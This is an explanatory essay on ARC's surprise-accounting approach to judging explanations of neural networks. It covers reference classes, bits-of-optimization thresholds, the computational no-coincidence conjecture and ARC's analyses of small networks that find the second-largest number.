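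The sum also depends on how many inputs the analyst includes. Hilton could include all 256, but a language model can receive more texts than anyone could list. If a behaviour occurs once in a million inputs, leaving it unexplained adds about 21 bits when the analyst counts a million inputs and about 21,400 when the analyst counts a billion. If the analyst counts only 40 of the circuit's inputs, the best explanation is that the final gate is an OR, with a total of 17.6 bits compared with 18.9 and 23 for the alternatives. ARC's introduction doesn't give a rule for choosing the number of inputs.

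Surprise accounting is harder to apply when nobody knows whether the behaviour is real. Hilton knew that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but a safety reviewer wants to find out whether a model ever does something dangerous. Hilton replied to this objection by suggesting starting from something that samples can establish, such as "the output is TRUE for at least 99% of inputs". The best explanation of that is probably still the one with all the patterns, which also shows that the output is TRUE for the other 1%. This works if the rare cases follow from the same structure as the common ones, but a backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) might not. Hilton also suggested finding an explanation of the model's general behaviour and then refining it to concentrate on rare events.

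### The reference class

Counting the final OR as 1 bit requires an assumption from outside the circuit, namely that the gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR and could not have been anything else. Hilton calls the circuits that could have occurred, together with their probabilities, a reference class. In the example's reference class, every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and every connection has a 50% chance of having a NOT.

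Other classes are just as easy to defend. Christiano and colleagues, for example, also allow XOR gates, which output TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE. If AND, OR and XOR are equally likely, the final OR costs log2(3), or 1.6 bits. Two of the nine possible combinations for a pair of gates consist of one AND and one OR, so each pair costs log2(9/2), or 2.2 bits. The table gives the cost of Hilton's full explanation in four classes.

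| Reference class | Final gate | Pairs of gates | NOTs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND and OR equally likely | 1 | 7 | 15 | 23 |
| AND, OR and XOR equally likely | 1.6 | 15.2 | 15 | 31.8 |
| 90% AND, 10% OR | 3.3 | 17.3 | 15 | 35.6 |
| The bottom half is always a negated copy of the top half, and the final gate is AND or OR with equal probability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first three classes, the full explanation is still far better than noticing only the final OR, which comes to between 107 and 110 bits. Reasonable changes to the class therefore don't affect which of Hilton's explanations is best, but they do change the total by more than half, which matters when comparing the total with a fixed number.

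The last class is a cheat because it moves nearly the whole explanation into the assumptions, where it isn't counted, like agreeing in advance on a one-bit name for a long string. The formula allows this, and for a real network it could be hard to tell a cheat from sensible background knowledge. An analyst who assumes that networks of a certain kind always contain a certain mechanism, because others have found it many times, is also moving part of the explanation into the assumptions, though with better justification.

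*AlgZoo* makes the same assumption of even odds for trained networks. It counts 1 bit for checking a weight's sign and 1 bit for checking whether its size is above or below 1. Even odds are reasonable for the sign, since training usually starts from random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive. It is less clear why a weight's size should be equally likely to fall on either side of 1. If only one weight in ten were larger than 1 in size, finding a large one would be 3.3 bits of surprise.

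### Attempts to settle the choice

When readers raised this criticism, Hilton agreed that the choice of class was somewhat arbitrary and an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise. ARC also wants to allow explanations that combine several classes, and perhaps some that rely on a subjective class with no exact probabilities. Hilton said a paper on these issues was in preparation but the core problem remained unsolved.

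A few months later, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, took up the related question of what makes a heuristic estimate reasonable. Their principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Suppose you have to guess the sum of the sixth decimals of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before you compute any of the twenty digits, you expect them to average 4.5, so you guess 90. You then compute the first digit, which is 5, and revise the guess to 90.5. After all twenty digits, your guess reaches the true sum, 78. If you could have predicted at the start that your guess would fall, you should have started with a lower one.

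One way to make this principle exact is to fix a distribution of problems and require the errors to average out over it. Like surprise accounting, this requires an agreed collection of possibilities. Christiano and colleagues tried this approach on the permanent of a square matrix. To compute a permanent, you choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. They combined three simple estimates of the permanent in the way that works best on average over matrices of random positive and negative numbers.

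The combined estimate was sometimes negative for matrices with no negative entries, whose permanents can't be negative. Such matrices are extremely rare in the distribution, so mistakes on them hardly affect the average. A more natural way of combining the three estimates avoids these impossible estimates, but its errors don't average out as required. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed. Agreeing on a distribution would therefore not guarantee a sensible estimate for a particular matrix or network.

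More recent thinking at ARC would count the choice of reference class toward an explanation's length. In a personal overview of the research at ARC in 2026, one of its researchers suggests encoding structure with ideas related to Kolmogorov complexity, such as sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object is a typical member. For Hilton's circuit, the set might be all the circuits made from a random half and its negated copy, joined by an OR. Using this set as the reference class would add the length of the program that specifies it to the length of the explanation.

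For a circuit this small, though, the choice of programming language could easily change that length by more than 23 bits. The researcher describes this part of ARC's work as half-baked and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

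## Where would a threshold that is not arbitrary come from?

To judge whether an explanation is good enough, we need a number to compare its total surprise with. ARC uses the bits of optimization, which measure how strongly training selected the network from the alternatives. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if its total surprise is no more than the bits of optimization. This threshold is supported by an argument, unlike a 95% pass mark. But the argument relies on an unproved principle about coincidences, and nobody has accurately measured the bits of optimization of a language model.

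### How much coincidence selection can explain

Suppose a friend introduces you to someone who has just tossed ten heads in a row. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits of surprise. If your friend asked 1,024 people to toss coins and picked whoever did best, that is 10 bits of selection, which is enough to account for the surprise and leaves nothing to explain. If your friend asked only 16 people, that is 4 bits of selection. The chance that any of them would toss ten heads is about 1 in 64, so you might start to suspect that the coin is biased.

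Training also selects. It starts from random weights and ends with weights that do unusually well. An explanation with a total surprise of S bits treats this success as a coincidence of probability 2^−S. If training applied B bits of optimization, it did the equivalent of picking the best of 2^B random networks, so the chance of finding such a coincidence is at most

2^B × 2^−S = 2^−(S − B).

If S is 30 bits larger than B, this probability is less than one in a billion. It is much more likely that the explanation has missed some structure, for example by counting several facts as separate coincidences when they have a common cause. If S is no larger than B, selection can account for all the coincidences, and we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

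Hilton gives a similar example. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of having some property, about 10 of them will have it by chance, and we shouldn't expect a special reason for each one. We should expect a reason only if the property is much more common than that.

Comparing two totals also makes the choice of reference class less of a problem. Allowing XOR gates in Hilton's circuit raises both the surprise of the full explanation and the selection needed to find a circuit with those patterns from 23 to 31.8 bits. An analyst could still cheat by choosing a class that has the structure built in, which would lower both numbers. For a trained network, though, the distribution from which the training program draws the initial weights is a natural class that the analyst doesn't choose.

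### A check on a circuit with a known history

The top half of Hilton's circuit was random, so no selection went into it. Making the bottom half a negated copy of the top fixed its 7 gates and 14 NOTs. The two connections into the final gate also had to match, and that gate had to be an OR. The construction therefore fixed 7 + 14 + 1 + 1 = 23 bits, which equals the total surprise of Hilton's explanation.

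This agreement is weak evidence for the rule, because the explanation lists the same facts that the construction fixed. The construction also fixed far more than it needed to, since about one in 20 random circuits of this shape always outputs TRUE. That happens when the final gate is an OR and the bottom half is TRUE whenever the top half is FALSE. For a single input with random NOTs, the probability that the two halves are related in this way is 1/2. Each layer of random gates changes the probability from p to (p² + 2p)/4, so after three layers it is about 0.098. The final gate is an OR half the time, so the probability that the circuit always outputs TRUE is 0.049, or 4.3 bits.

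Suppose Hilton had found the same circuit by drawing random circuits until one always output TRUE. That search would have used about 4.3 bits of optimization, so the 23-bit explanation would have failed, even though it proves that the output is always TRUE. An explanation could still pass if it included only two facts: the final gate is an OR (1 bit), and the bottom half is TRUE whenever the top half is FALSE (3.3 bits). Anyone can check this layer by layer without running all 256 inputs. The threshold therefore depends on how someone found the circuit, and a correct proof can fail because it includes more detail than the behaviour requires.

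### Upper bounds on the bits of optimization

Nobody has a list of the choices that training fixed in a neural network. The easiest substitute is the storage size of the weights. Weights that take up b bits have at most 2^b possible settings, so specifying one takes at most b bits. Pythia 31M is a small language model with about 31 million parameters. Its weights file on EleutherAI's *pythia-31m* page is 86.2 megabytes, or about 690 million bits.

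Using an upper bound as the threshold makes the test too lenient. If an explanation's total surprise is over 690 million bits, it has missed something, but a lower total is only weak evidence that the explanation is complete. ARC uses the bound to reject case-by-case explanations of deep networks, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth and soon exceeds the size of the weights.

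A more direct approach is to estimate how likely random weights are to do as well as the trained ones. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained weights and move in many random directions, each time until the network's predictions have changed by more than a set tolerance. They use the distances to estimate the size of the region in which the network behaves almost the same, then calculate the probability that randomly drawn initial weights would land there.

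For Pythia 31M, this probability was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per parameter. That is well above the storage size. One likely reason is that the region is much wider in some directions than in others, and random directions nearly always miss the widest parts. Suppose its radius is 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Almost every random direction reaches the edge at a distance of about 1.4, but a sphere of the same volume would have a radius of 10. Estimating the volume from 1.4 instead of 10 would add about 2.8 bits per parameter, or nearly 90 million bits for a network of this size.

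Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by searching more often in directions that seem to affect the network less. They also show that their method is extremely unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so the number of bits is a reliable upper bound, though they say it is unclear how close the estimate is to the truth. The initial distribution could also contribute to the high figure. It gives very large weights a tiny probability, so a network whose weights grew a lot during training would count as more improbable than its storage size suggests.

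The result also depends on the tolerance, which for Pythia was an average KL divergence of 0.01. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume shrank with the tolerance roughly as it would for a simple bowl-shaped region. At that rate, halving the tolerance adds half a bit per parameter, or more than 15 million bits in total.

Their test is also stricter than ARC's rule requires. It counts only networks that make nearly the same predictions as Pythia, whereas ARC's rule concerns how well a network performs. Another network could predict text equally well but make different mistakes. Counting those networks too would raise the probability and reduce the bits of optimization.

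The method is more convincing for comparisons. The estimated number of bits rose as Pythia trained, as it should if the network was learning. Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with one they had trained to do well on its ordinary training images but badly on a held-out set. The second classifier had more bits, even when they measured both on images outside the held-out set.

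### An estimate from singular learning theory

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect minimum description length to singular learning theory, the mathematics of models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. The share of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. Landing in this region by chance therefore takes about

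λ × log2(1/ε) bits.

In a model with two parameters that both matter, λ is 1. If ε is 1/256, that gives 8 bits. If one of the parameters has no effect, λ falls to 1/2, which gives 4 bits. Urdshals and colleagues also give a more complicated two-parameter example in which λ is 1/4, which gives 2 bits.

They prove that, for n data points, there is a two-part code whose length exceeds the ideal by λ log n plus terms that grow more slowly. In a model with no redundancy, λ is half the number of parameters, which gives the penalty used in the Bayesian information criterion. Neural networks are highly redundant, so their λ should be lower.

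To test the theory, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and recorded how many distinct values each weight needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of at least 0.98. This is good evidence that the estimates are informative about how far a network can be compressed.

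The sizes of the estimates are much less believable. They were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues list as an unrealistic result. If λ were 500 and there were a trillion data points, λ log2(n) would be about 20,000 bits, the size of a page of plain text, and it is hard to believe that a language model's training selected so little. The estimates also change with a setting of the method that in theory shouldn't affect them.

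| Rough estimate for Pythia 31M | Bits of optimization |
|---|---|
| λ log2(n), with λ = 500 and a trillion data points | 20,000 |
| Size of the weights file | 690 million |
| Chance that random weights would behave almost the same | 1.2 billion |

The highest estimate is 60,000 times the lowest. A hidden mechanism that took 10,000 bits to describe would not visibly change a comparison with either of the larger figures.

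Estimates based on volume also treat training as a random search. In the strongest version of this idea, a network's chance of emerging from training depends only on its loss and its initial probability. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks, but their results are consistent with weaker versions, in which training tends to find solutions that occupy more volume. If training also favors some solutions for other reasons, volume doesn't measure how strongly training selected them.

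### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's threshold would be useless if a network could do well without any explanation that fits in few enough bits. ARC is confident that this doesn't happen because of a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the decimals of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

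One real example of such a surprise is that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman notes that mathematicians understood why heuristically, but that their proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Neyman proposes a version of Gowers's principle that is precise enough to be disproved. It concerns reversible circuits, in which you can always work out a gate's inputs from its outputs. The circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

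When n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million of them to do so. The probability that none does is roughly e^(−2^20), a surprise of 1.5 million bits. A circuit of the size Neyman suggests takes fewer than 250,000 bits to specify, so it is unlikely that even one of all the circuits of that size would have this property by chance.

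Some circuits have the property anyway. One that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and its structure makes the reason obvious. Neyman's conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind. More exactly, there is a checking program that receives a circuit and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

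- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

The advice serves as the explanation, but it doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Whether an input breaks the property then depends only on those 2n bits. When the last n of them are zeros, they have 2^n possible settings, each with about a 1 in 2^n chance of breaking the property, so the chance that none does is about 37%. The checking program has to accept this structure as a reason, even though most circuits that share it lack the property. A safety reviewer would need to know that an accepted explanation can support a false claim.

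Requiring the program to reject all circuits without the property would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists believe is false. The 99% version is much easier to satisfy, because the program can accept any circuit that looks unlike a random one. The exact percentage may not matter much, because *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

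ARC first tried a conjecture about circuits that always output TRUE, but this failed because many kinds of random circuit do so too often for it to be surprising. A checking program could also do well by trying a few inputs. Reversible circuits appear to avoid both problems.

### What would refute it

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every checking program fails, either by missing circuits that have the property or by accepting too many random ones. They couldn't do this by presenting a family of circuits and proving that each has the property, because a version of that proof could serve as the advice. Neyman replied that someone might still prove that such circuits exist without identifying any. If the conjecture is true, Neyman doubts that anyone can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has the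 property purely by chance.

There is little direct evidence. ARC looked at small reversible circuits with the property, and their structure made the reason immediately clear. According to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC also proved a similar statement about graphs (points joined by lines) that contain far more triangles than expected by chance, but decided this setting was too simple to be interesting. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture about circuits is false.

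One critic in the discussion argued that most truths about computation are arbitrary, with no shorter explanation than running the program. Hilton replied with the example of the 1,024 possibilities. If you examine enough programs, a few will do something odd, and the principle doesn't require a reason for each. But nobody in the discussion refuted the critic's other argument, based on Gödel's work on the limits of proof, that any fixed system for giving reasons will leave some truths with only enormously long explanations.

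The conjecture could be true even if nobody can meet ARC's threshold. It allows advice of polynomial length, which could be much longer than the circuit. Neyman suspects that advice of roughly the circuit's length is enough, but for a neural network that would correspond to the storage size of the weights, which may be far more than the bits of optimization.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations. But he gives less than a 50% chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Neyman says that if the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

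### Is the training program already an explanation?

Anyone who has trained a network already has a short description of it: "run this training program with this random seed". Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, discusses the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the seed are enough to reproduce it exactly. If these take a million bits and the weights take 640 million, the description is 640 times shorter than a printout of the weights. It has no errors to correct, but it doesn't explain how AlphaZero chooses a move.

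Surprise accounting partly deals with this. Running the training program produces a network, but somebody still has to play games with it to find out that it wins, and those surprising results add to the total. The learning algorithm favors whatever wins, which explains why AlphaZero is good overall and could be used to argue that the wins are no surprise. But that explanation would be little help to someone who wanted to know whether the network had a weakness in some unusual position.

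Winer's answer starts from sophistication, which separates the structure in an object from its random details. A record of 1,000 coin tosses has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 1,000 bits, but there is nothing in it to understand. Its sophistication is close to zero, because a very short program can specify the set of all 1,000-bit strings, and the record is a typical member. In the same way, an explanation of a network could describe a distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) similarly suggests dividing trained weights into a random part and a structured part that training selected for low loss, but leaves the details to future work.

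Sophistication alone doesn't rule out the training program, because the networks that program could produce with different seeds also form a set, and AlphaZero is presumably a typical member. Winer therefore adds limits on running time. For example, a very short program can list all the primes below a million by trying to divide each number by every smaller one. A slightly longer program can do it much faster by crossing out the multiples of each prime it finds. A program that prints a stored list is faster still, but it has to contain the whole list. The second program is longer than the first because it uses the fact that a prime's larger multiples are never prime.

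For AlphaZero, the training program is short but very slow. If the time limit is too tight to repeat the training, the shortest program that meets it has to contain some of what the network learned. With the tightest limits, it may have to contain something close to a copy of the weights. Winer suggests that an explanation might consist of a sequence of such programs, each longer and faster than the one before. The training program would be part of the explanation but not enough on its own.

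This is a reasonable reply to the objection, but it doesn't yet give a threshold, because somebody would have to choose the time limits and decide how to combine the program lengths into one total to compare with the bits of optimization. Winer offers the idea only as a possibility and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

A short explanation could also exist but be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights had been scrambled this way, the original network and the scrambling method might explain the scrambled network in few bits, but nobody could recover them from the weights. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as the network acquires it. If that is the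 only reliable way to find the explanation, an auditor who receives only the finished weights may be unable to meet the threshold.

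## What happens when the threshold is applied to small trained networks?

ARC claims to fully understand one trained network with 10 parameters and, less firmly, another with 32. Its researchers have also put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 parameters, but failed. All three networks find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are part of the work behind *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC released so that others could try to explain them.

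The networks in *AlgZoo* perform simple tasks that any current language model can do. ARC therefore considers understanding them practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. It also thinks the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones.

### A network that reads one number at a time

The second-largest-number networks are recurrent, which means that they read a sequence one item at a time and keep a short list of numbers, called the hidden state, as a memory. For a network with d hidden neurons and a sequence of n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, the equations are:

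h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

scores = W_oh hₙ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_hi contains the weights from the input to the hidden neurons, W_hh the weights from the old hidden state to the new one, and W_oh the weights from the last hidden state to the scores. Each position gets one score, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

For d neurons and n inputs, the three tables of weights contain d + d² + nd parameters. That makes 10 parameters for 2 neurons and 2 inputs, 32 for 4 neurons and 3 inputs, and 432 for 16 neurons and 10 inputs. ARC measures accuracy on inputs drawn at random from a standard bell curve centred on zero.

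### Ten parameters, six regions

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The network is right if Δ is positive whenever x₀ is larger than x₁, and negative whenever x₁ is larger.

The first step is to rescale the neurons. If you divide all the weights going into a ReLU neuron by 5 and multiply all the weights coming out of it by 5, the network's outputs stay the same. ARC uses this to make both input weights 1 or −1. In the trained network, they are 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second.

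After the network has read x₀, the first neuron therefore holds x₀ if it is positive, and the second holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative. The other neuron holds zero. The network then reads x₁ and updates both:

new first neuron = ReLU(x₁ − p × old first + q × old second)

new second neuron = ReLU(−x₁ + r × old first − s × old second)

In the trained network, p and s are positive and at most 1, and q and r are at least 1. Because of the signs of the output weights, the first neuron lowers Δ and the second raises it, so Δ = B × second − A × first, where A and B are positive.

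Once you know which neurons are above zero, Δ is a linear formula. There are six cases, each covering a wedge-shaped region of the input plane.

| x₀ | x₁ | Neurons above zero | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above r x₀ | First | A(p x₀ − x₁) |
| Positive | Between p x₀ and r x₀ | Both | (Ap + Br) x₀ − (A + B) x₁ |
| Positive | Below p x₀ | Second | B(r x₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Above s x₀ | First | A(q x₀ − x₁) |
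| Negative | Between q x₀ and s x₀ | Both | (Aq + Bs) x₀ − (A + B) x₁ |
| Negative | Below q x₀ | Second | B(s x₀ − x₁) |

In the four regions where only one neuron is above zero, Δ always has the right sign. In the first row, for example, x₁ is larger than x₀ and p is at most 1, so p x₀ − x₁ must be negative.

The line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, runs through the other two regions. In those regions, Δ has the right sign everywhere only if the two coefficients are equal, so that Δ is a multiple of x₀ − x₁. In the trained network, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11).

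The error rate follows from that small difference. In each middle region, the network changes its answer along a line with a slope of about 1 + 1/2,048 or 1 − 1/2,048, when the slope should be exactly 1. At 45 degrees, a small change in slope turns a line by half as many radians, so the network is wrong in a sliver 1/4,096 of a radian wide. The two slivers add up to 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of numbers from a bell curve are equally likely to point in any direction, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the predicted error rate is

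1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

ARC found that this was very close to the measured rate. The analysis also shows how to build a perfect network by hand. Setting p, q, r and s to 1 and each output weight to 1 or −1, with the same sign as before, makes Δ equal to 2(x₀ − x₁) for every pair of numbers.

### Where the 40 bits come from

The behaviour to be explained here is the network's accuracy. The calculation gives that accuracy almost exactly, so the surprise left after this explanation is close to zero. In the logic circuit example, the remaining surprise was a sum over all 256 inputs, but this network has infinitely many possible inputs.

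The rest of the total is the surprise of the explanation. Rescaling adds nothing because it works for any weights, and deriving the linear formulas adds nothing once the signs and sizes of the weights are known. ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in absolute value. It adds 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions, and 22 bits for the near-equalities in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each. The explanation's surprise is therefore 40 bits.

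The 4 bits for the outer regions are redundant. In the first row of the table, comparing the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ means comparing Ap with A, which is the same as checking whether p is less than 1. The 14 bits already include that check, and the same is true of the other three regions.

A weaker set of facts is also enough to explain the accuracy. The input weights must have opposite signs, but it doesn't matter which neuron has which, so this takes 1 bit instead of 2. Only the combined effect of each neuron on Δ matters, so two of the four output signs are unnecessary. The argument still works if p or s is negative, as long as neither is above 1. If signs and sizes have even odds, as ARC assumes, the bounds on p and s each have a probability of 3/4 and a surprise of about 0.4 bits. q and r need no further conditions, because the near-equalities imply that they are above 1 whenever p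 and s are below it.

| Facts about the network | ARC's count | Weaker facts |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 2 | 1 |
| Output weights | 4 | 2 |
| Recurrent weights | 8 | 0.8 |
| Coefficients in the outer regions | 4 | 0 |
| Near-equalities in the middle regions | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 40 | 25.8 |

### Is 40 bits low enough?

An explanation counts as a full understanding only if its total is no more than the bits of optimization. ARC says that the total of 40 bits "plausibly" matches the optimization, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle regions almost equal. That is a good reason to count the 22 bits as optimization, but it gives less support for counting the other 18.

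The size of the weights isn't a useful threshold here. Ten weights at 32 bits each take up 320 bits, so an explanation eight times as long as ARC's would also pass.

The shorter list gives a better estimate because its conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If the input weights have the same sign, the network loses x₀ whenever x₀ has the opposite sign. If either neuron pushes Δ the wrong way, the network fails even when x₀ is zero. If we keep ARC's odds, about one random network in 60 million should do as well as the trained one, which is about 26 bits of optimization. By this measure, ARC's explanation is 14 bits too long, and the weaker one just meets the threshold.

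The same thing happened with the logic circuit. ARC can derive the network's error rate from the weights and repair its faults by hand, so it seems to understand the network. The test is probably sensitive to how the accounting is done, which can change the result on a network this small.

The 26 bits still depend on odds that ARC chose for convenience. A firmer check would draw random weights from the training program's starting distribution and count how many of the resulting networks are at least as accurate as the trained one. This is feasible for ten parameters because each network's error rate is a sum of angles. At one success in 60 million, a few billion draws would give a reasonable estimate. The same check would replace the 11 bits for each near-equality with a measured figure. If the coefficients of untrained networks usually differ by half as much as ARC's count implies, each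 near-equality is worth 10 bits.

The figure also depends on how "at least as well" is defined. ARC trained the networks to minimise loss, with a small penalty on large weights, rather than to maximise accuracy. A network with a nearly perfect decision line can still have a high loss if its scores are too close together. Counting only networks that match the trained one's loss would give a higher figure, perhaps high enough for the 40-bit explanation to pass. But the explanation should then account for the loss too, and it accounts only for the accuracy.

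### Thirty-two parameters and approximate symmetries

The network for three numbers has 4 hidden neurons and is 98.5% accurate. ARC analysed it in broadly the same way, but this network has enough regions that ARC wouldn't accept checking every one as an adequate explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce both the computation and the surprise.

In the two-number network, if p equalled s, q equalled r and A equalled B, the three regions with a negative x₀ would mirror the three with a positive x₀. One near-equality would then cover both middle regions, saving 11 bits. But establishing the three equalities to the same precision would take about 33 bits, so the symmetry isn't worth using there. In a network with thousands of regions, the same few equalities could halve the number of checks and save far more bits than they take to establish.

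Some symmetries come from the task. The second-largest of three numbers is also the second-smallest, so the right answer stays the same if you change the sign of all three. But a trained network need not respect this symmetry exactly. When a symmetry is approximate, the explanation has to either describe the differences between the two halves, which takes more bits, or ignore them, which makes the estimate less accurate.

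ARC's notes on this network, by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton, include two estimates of its accuracy that take different amounts of computation, depending on which symmetries they use. Both estimates are roughly as efficient as estimating the accuracy from random samples. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, but says this is less clear than for the smaller network.

The result is understandably less clear for the network with 32 weights. In the two-number network, most of the optimization plausibly went into two near-equalities that are easy to identify. With 32 weights and several overlapping approximate symmetries, it is much harder to tell which facts training had to fix and which merely happened to be true. The error rate is also 1 in 67 instead of 1 in 13,000, so the explanation has to account for a substantial number of mistakes as well as the right answers.

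ARC again used its analysis to build a better network by hand. The new network is right 99.99% of the time and makes about 150 times fewer mistakes than the trained one. This is strong evidence that ARC understands a way to do the task with such a network, but a hand-built network that makes fewer mistakes can show less about why the trained one makes them.

### Too many regions

Checking every region worked for two numbers because there were only six regions. The first number gives two cases, positive and negative, and the second splits each into three. If each further number also split every region into three, a network that reads ten numbers would have 2 × 3⁹, or 39,366, regions. Even at one bit per region, the explanation would be much longer than the weights of the 432-parameter network, which take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each.

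The gap widens quickly as sequences get longer because a recurrent network uses the same W_hi and W_hh at every step. Going from ten numbers to twenty adds only 160 output weights, bringing the total to 18,944 bits, but at the same rate of splitting, the number of regions rises to 2.3 billion. With 16 neurons instead of 2, each step could also split a region into many more than three pieces.

The amount of computation grows in the same way. In two dimensions, each region is a wedge, and its angle determines its share of the inputs. Regions in ten dimensions have many more faces, and calculating the share of even one can take a lot of work. Estimating the network's accuracy by running it on random sequences soon takes less computation.

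### Five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and has an accuracy of 95.3%. Since checking regions was hopeless, ARC looked for neurons that compute something recognisable. It found two, neurons 2 and 4, that work together and receive almost nothing from the other neurons. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4

new neuron 4 = ReLU(latest number − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

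Together, the two neurons store the largest number so far. Suppose the inputs are 0.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. After the 0.5, neuron 2 holds 0 and neuron 4 holds 0.5. After the 2, neuron 2 holds the old maximum, 0.5, and neuron 4 holds the increase, 1.5. After each of the last two inputs, neuron 2 holds 2 and neuron 4 holds 0, because neither input is larger than 2.

Three more neurons use these two. All five count zero as one of the numbers, so the maximum never falls below zero.

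| Neuron | Approximate value | After 0.5, 2, 1.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Maximum without the latest number | 2 |
| 4 | Amount by which the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | Maximum minus the latest number | 1 |
| 6 | The same, leaving the second most recent number out of the maximum | 1 |
| 1 | The same, leaving the third most recent number out of the maximum | 0.5 |

Leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum falls to the second-largest. In the example, neuron 1 leaves out the 2, and its value is 0.5 lower than neuron 7's, so the 2 was the largest number and the second-largest is 1.5.

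ARC extended this idea to a hand-built network that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and computes the maximum of the rest. It needs 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time. Most of its mistakes may come from counting zero as one of the numbers. If fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, the second-largest is below zero and these neurons can't represent it. The chance of this is 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%.

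This is still far from explaining the trained network. That network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be using the 22-neuron design unchanged, and ARC has not matched most of its neurons to anything in that design. The five decoded neurons were the easy ones because few other neurons feed into them. Most of the other 11 have many more connections.

Another problem is that ARC treated weights close to 1 as exactly 1 and weights close to 0 as absent, without calculating the resulting error. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, so such errors can grow. If a weight that carries a value from one step to the next were 1.03 instead of 1, the value would grow by about 30% over nine steps instead of staying constant. ARC notes that the error becomes more significant for the more complex neurons.

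An estimate of the trained network's accuracy has to account for all the places where the network departs from a clean algorithm, because its mistakes come from those departures. Using the hand-built network's 99% accuracy as the estimate would give an error of 3.7 percentage points. Running the trained network on about 33 random sequences typically gives an estimate just as close.

ARC expects that a good estimate would have to combine this kind of analysis of neurons with the symmetries and case-checking that worked on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of the analysis. It has made finding such an estimate an open challenge. To rule out lucky guesses, a method has to do well on average over many versions of the network, made by adding random noise to its weights or by retraining it from other random starting points.

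### Attempts since publication

Several people have attempted the challenge. One commenter on ARC's post found that four of the neurons, including three of the five ARC had decoded, follow a simple formula. Each neuron's activation is roughly a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The formula fits the activations with an R² of 0.992 overall, but only about 0.95 on some subsets. The commenter could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern and didn't know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

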